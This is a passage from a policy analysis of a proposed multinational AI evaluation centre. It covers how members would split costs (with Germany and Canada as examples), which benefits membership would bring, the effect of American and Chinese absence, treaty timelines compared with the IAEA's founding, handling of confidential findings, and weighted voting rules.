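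Germany could instead run its own small evaluator, like the one in the earlier cost example. With ten models, this would cost £8 million a year, less than the £9.24 million Germany would contribute to the common centre under the mixed rule. The centre would have three times the staff, but Germany might still prefer full control of its own evaluator. If the members capped each contribution at 25% of the centre's budget, Germany would pay £6 million. The other members would have to cover the £3.24 million difference, and Canada's contribution would rise to about £5.3 million if they split that amount in proportion to GDP.

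Membership benefits could include priority for local tests, places for visiting staff, private test questions and unpublished findings. Some of these are worth less than they seem. Suppose the centre tested ten models a year for Finland in both Finnish and Swedish. At the earlier estimate of 26 hours per model in each language, marking would take 520 hours and cost about £46,000. Finland would not pay £800,000 for that, even if it included translation.

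Findings from testing a model before release would be worth far more to Finland, because it could not buy them elsewhere. But the centre could offer them only if developers agreed, and after AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, no founding government could promise their agreement.

The centre should share urgent warnings with non-members too. If Moldova did not know that a model could break into a common type of hospital software, criminals could take over Moldovan computers and use them to attack members. It would be sensible for the centre to publish dangers and advice for everyone, and reserve tailored tests, training and a vote for those who pay. The Paris repository would fit this arrangement, although it would make staying out a little more attractive.

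Governments could also agree that the centre will open only once countries responsible for 90% of the budget have joined. Under the uncapped mixed rule, Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands each pay more than 10%, so if any of them stayed out, the centre would not open. The six smaller countries together pay 18%, so some of them would have to join as well.

### American and Chinese absence

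A body without the United States and China would have no legal authority over developers in the two leading AI countries. If it set dues by the UN's scale of assessments, it would also be short of money. The two countries pay about 42% of the UN's regular budget, so the other members' dues would have to rise by more than 70% to cover the shortfall.

Without the United States, a common evaluator could still examine most released models, but it could not guarantee tests before release. Anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi K3. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris to help qualified independent experts evaluate their models, though US government orders would override those promises.

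The United States and China may both be willing to take part in some form. The United States is already a member of the Network, and on 20 September senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. Founders could offer both countries observer seats and share incident warnings with them from the start, without needing their agreement to open the evaluator.

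### The time a treaty takes

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable for harm.

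The IAEA came into being in July 1957, 43 months after President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow more than 500-fold in that time. A capability threshold written into the first draft of a treaty would be useless by the time the treaty took effect. Governments should therefore put only the procedure for setting thresholds into the treaty and let a technical committee update the numbers.

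Spielkamp gives a good reason not to wait for a treaty, but governments can negotiate one while enforcing existing laws. Enforcement in Brussels or Washington also wouldn't give Kenya a way to request a test.

### Secrets in a larger group

More members mean more possible leaks, but a centre could limit the risk by copying the IAEA, whose inspectors see sensitive details of nuclear plants while member governments receive mainly the conclusions. The centre's staff would read full transcripts and send members a summary. A developer might prefer giving access to one screened team of 60 people rather than to ten institutes.

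Members would then have to trust conclusions they couldn't check. The US government might also object to a team with staff from ten countries, however carefully the centre screened them. Like the AI Office, the centre would probably have weaker ties to intelligence agencies than AISI does.

### Votes and the largest payer

If votes followed contributions under the uncapped mixed rule, Germany and Canada would hold 56% of them and could together outvote the rest. With one vote per country, the six smallest contributors could outvote the other four while paying only 18% of the budget. The larger countries probably wouldn't accept that for long.

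The members could require every proposal to have the support of a majority of countries and of countries that contribute a majority of the money. Germany and Canada would then need four more countries to pass a proposal, and the six smallest members could not pass one alone. Germany would not have a veto either, because Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, Norway and any one other country would have enough votes and money to overrule it. Governments should use these votes to set budgets and priorities, and leave scoring tests to the centre's scientists.

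No voting rule can stop the largest payer from threatening to leave. The centre could protect itself with a two-year notice period and a reserve of £9.24 million, equal to one year of Germany's contribution. Building the reserve over five years would add about 8% to members' annual bills.
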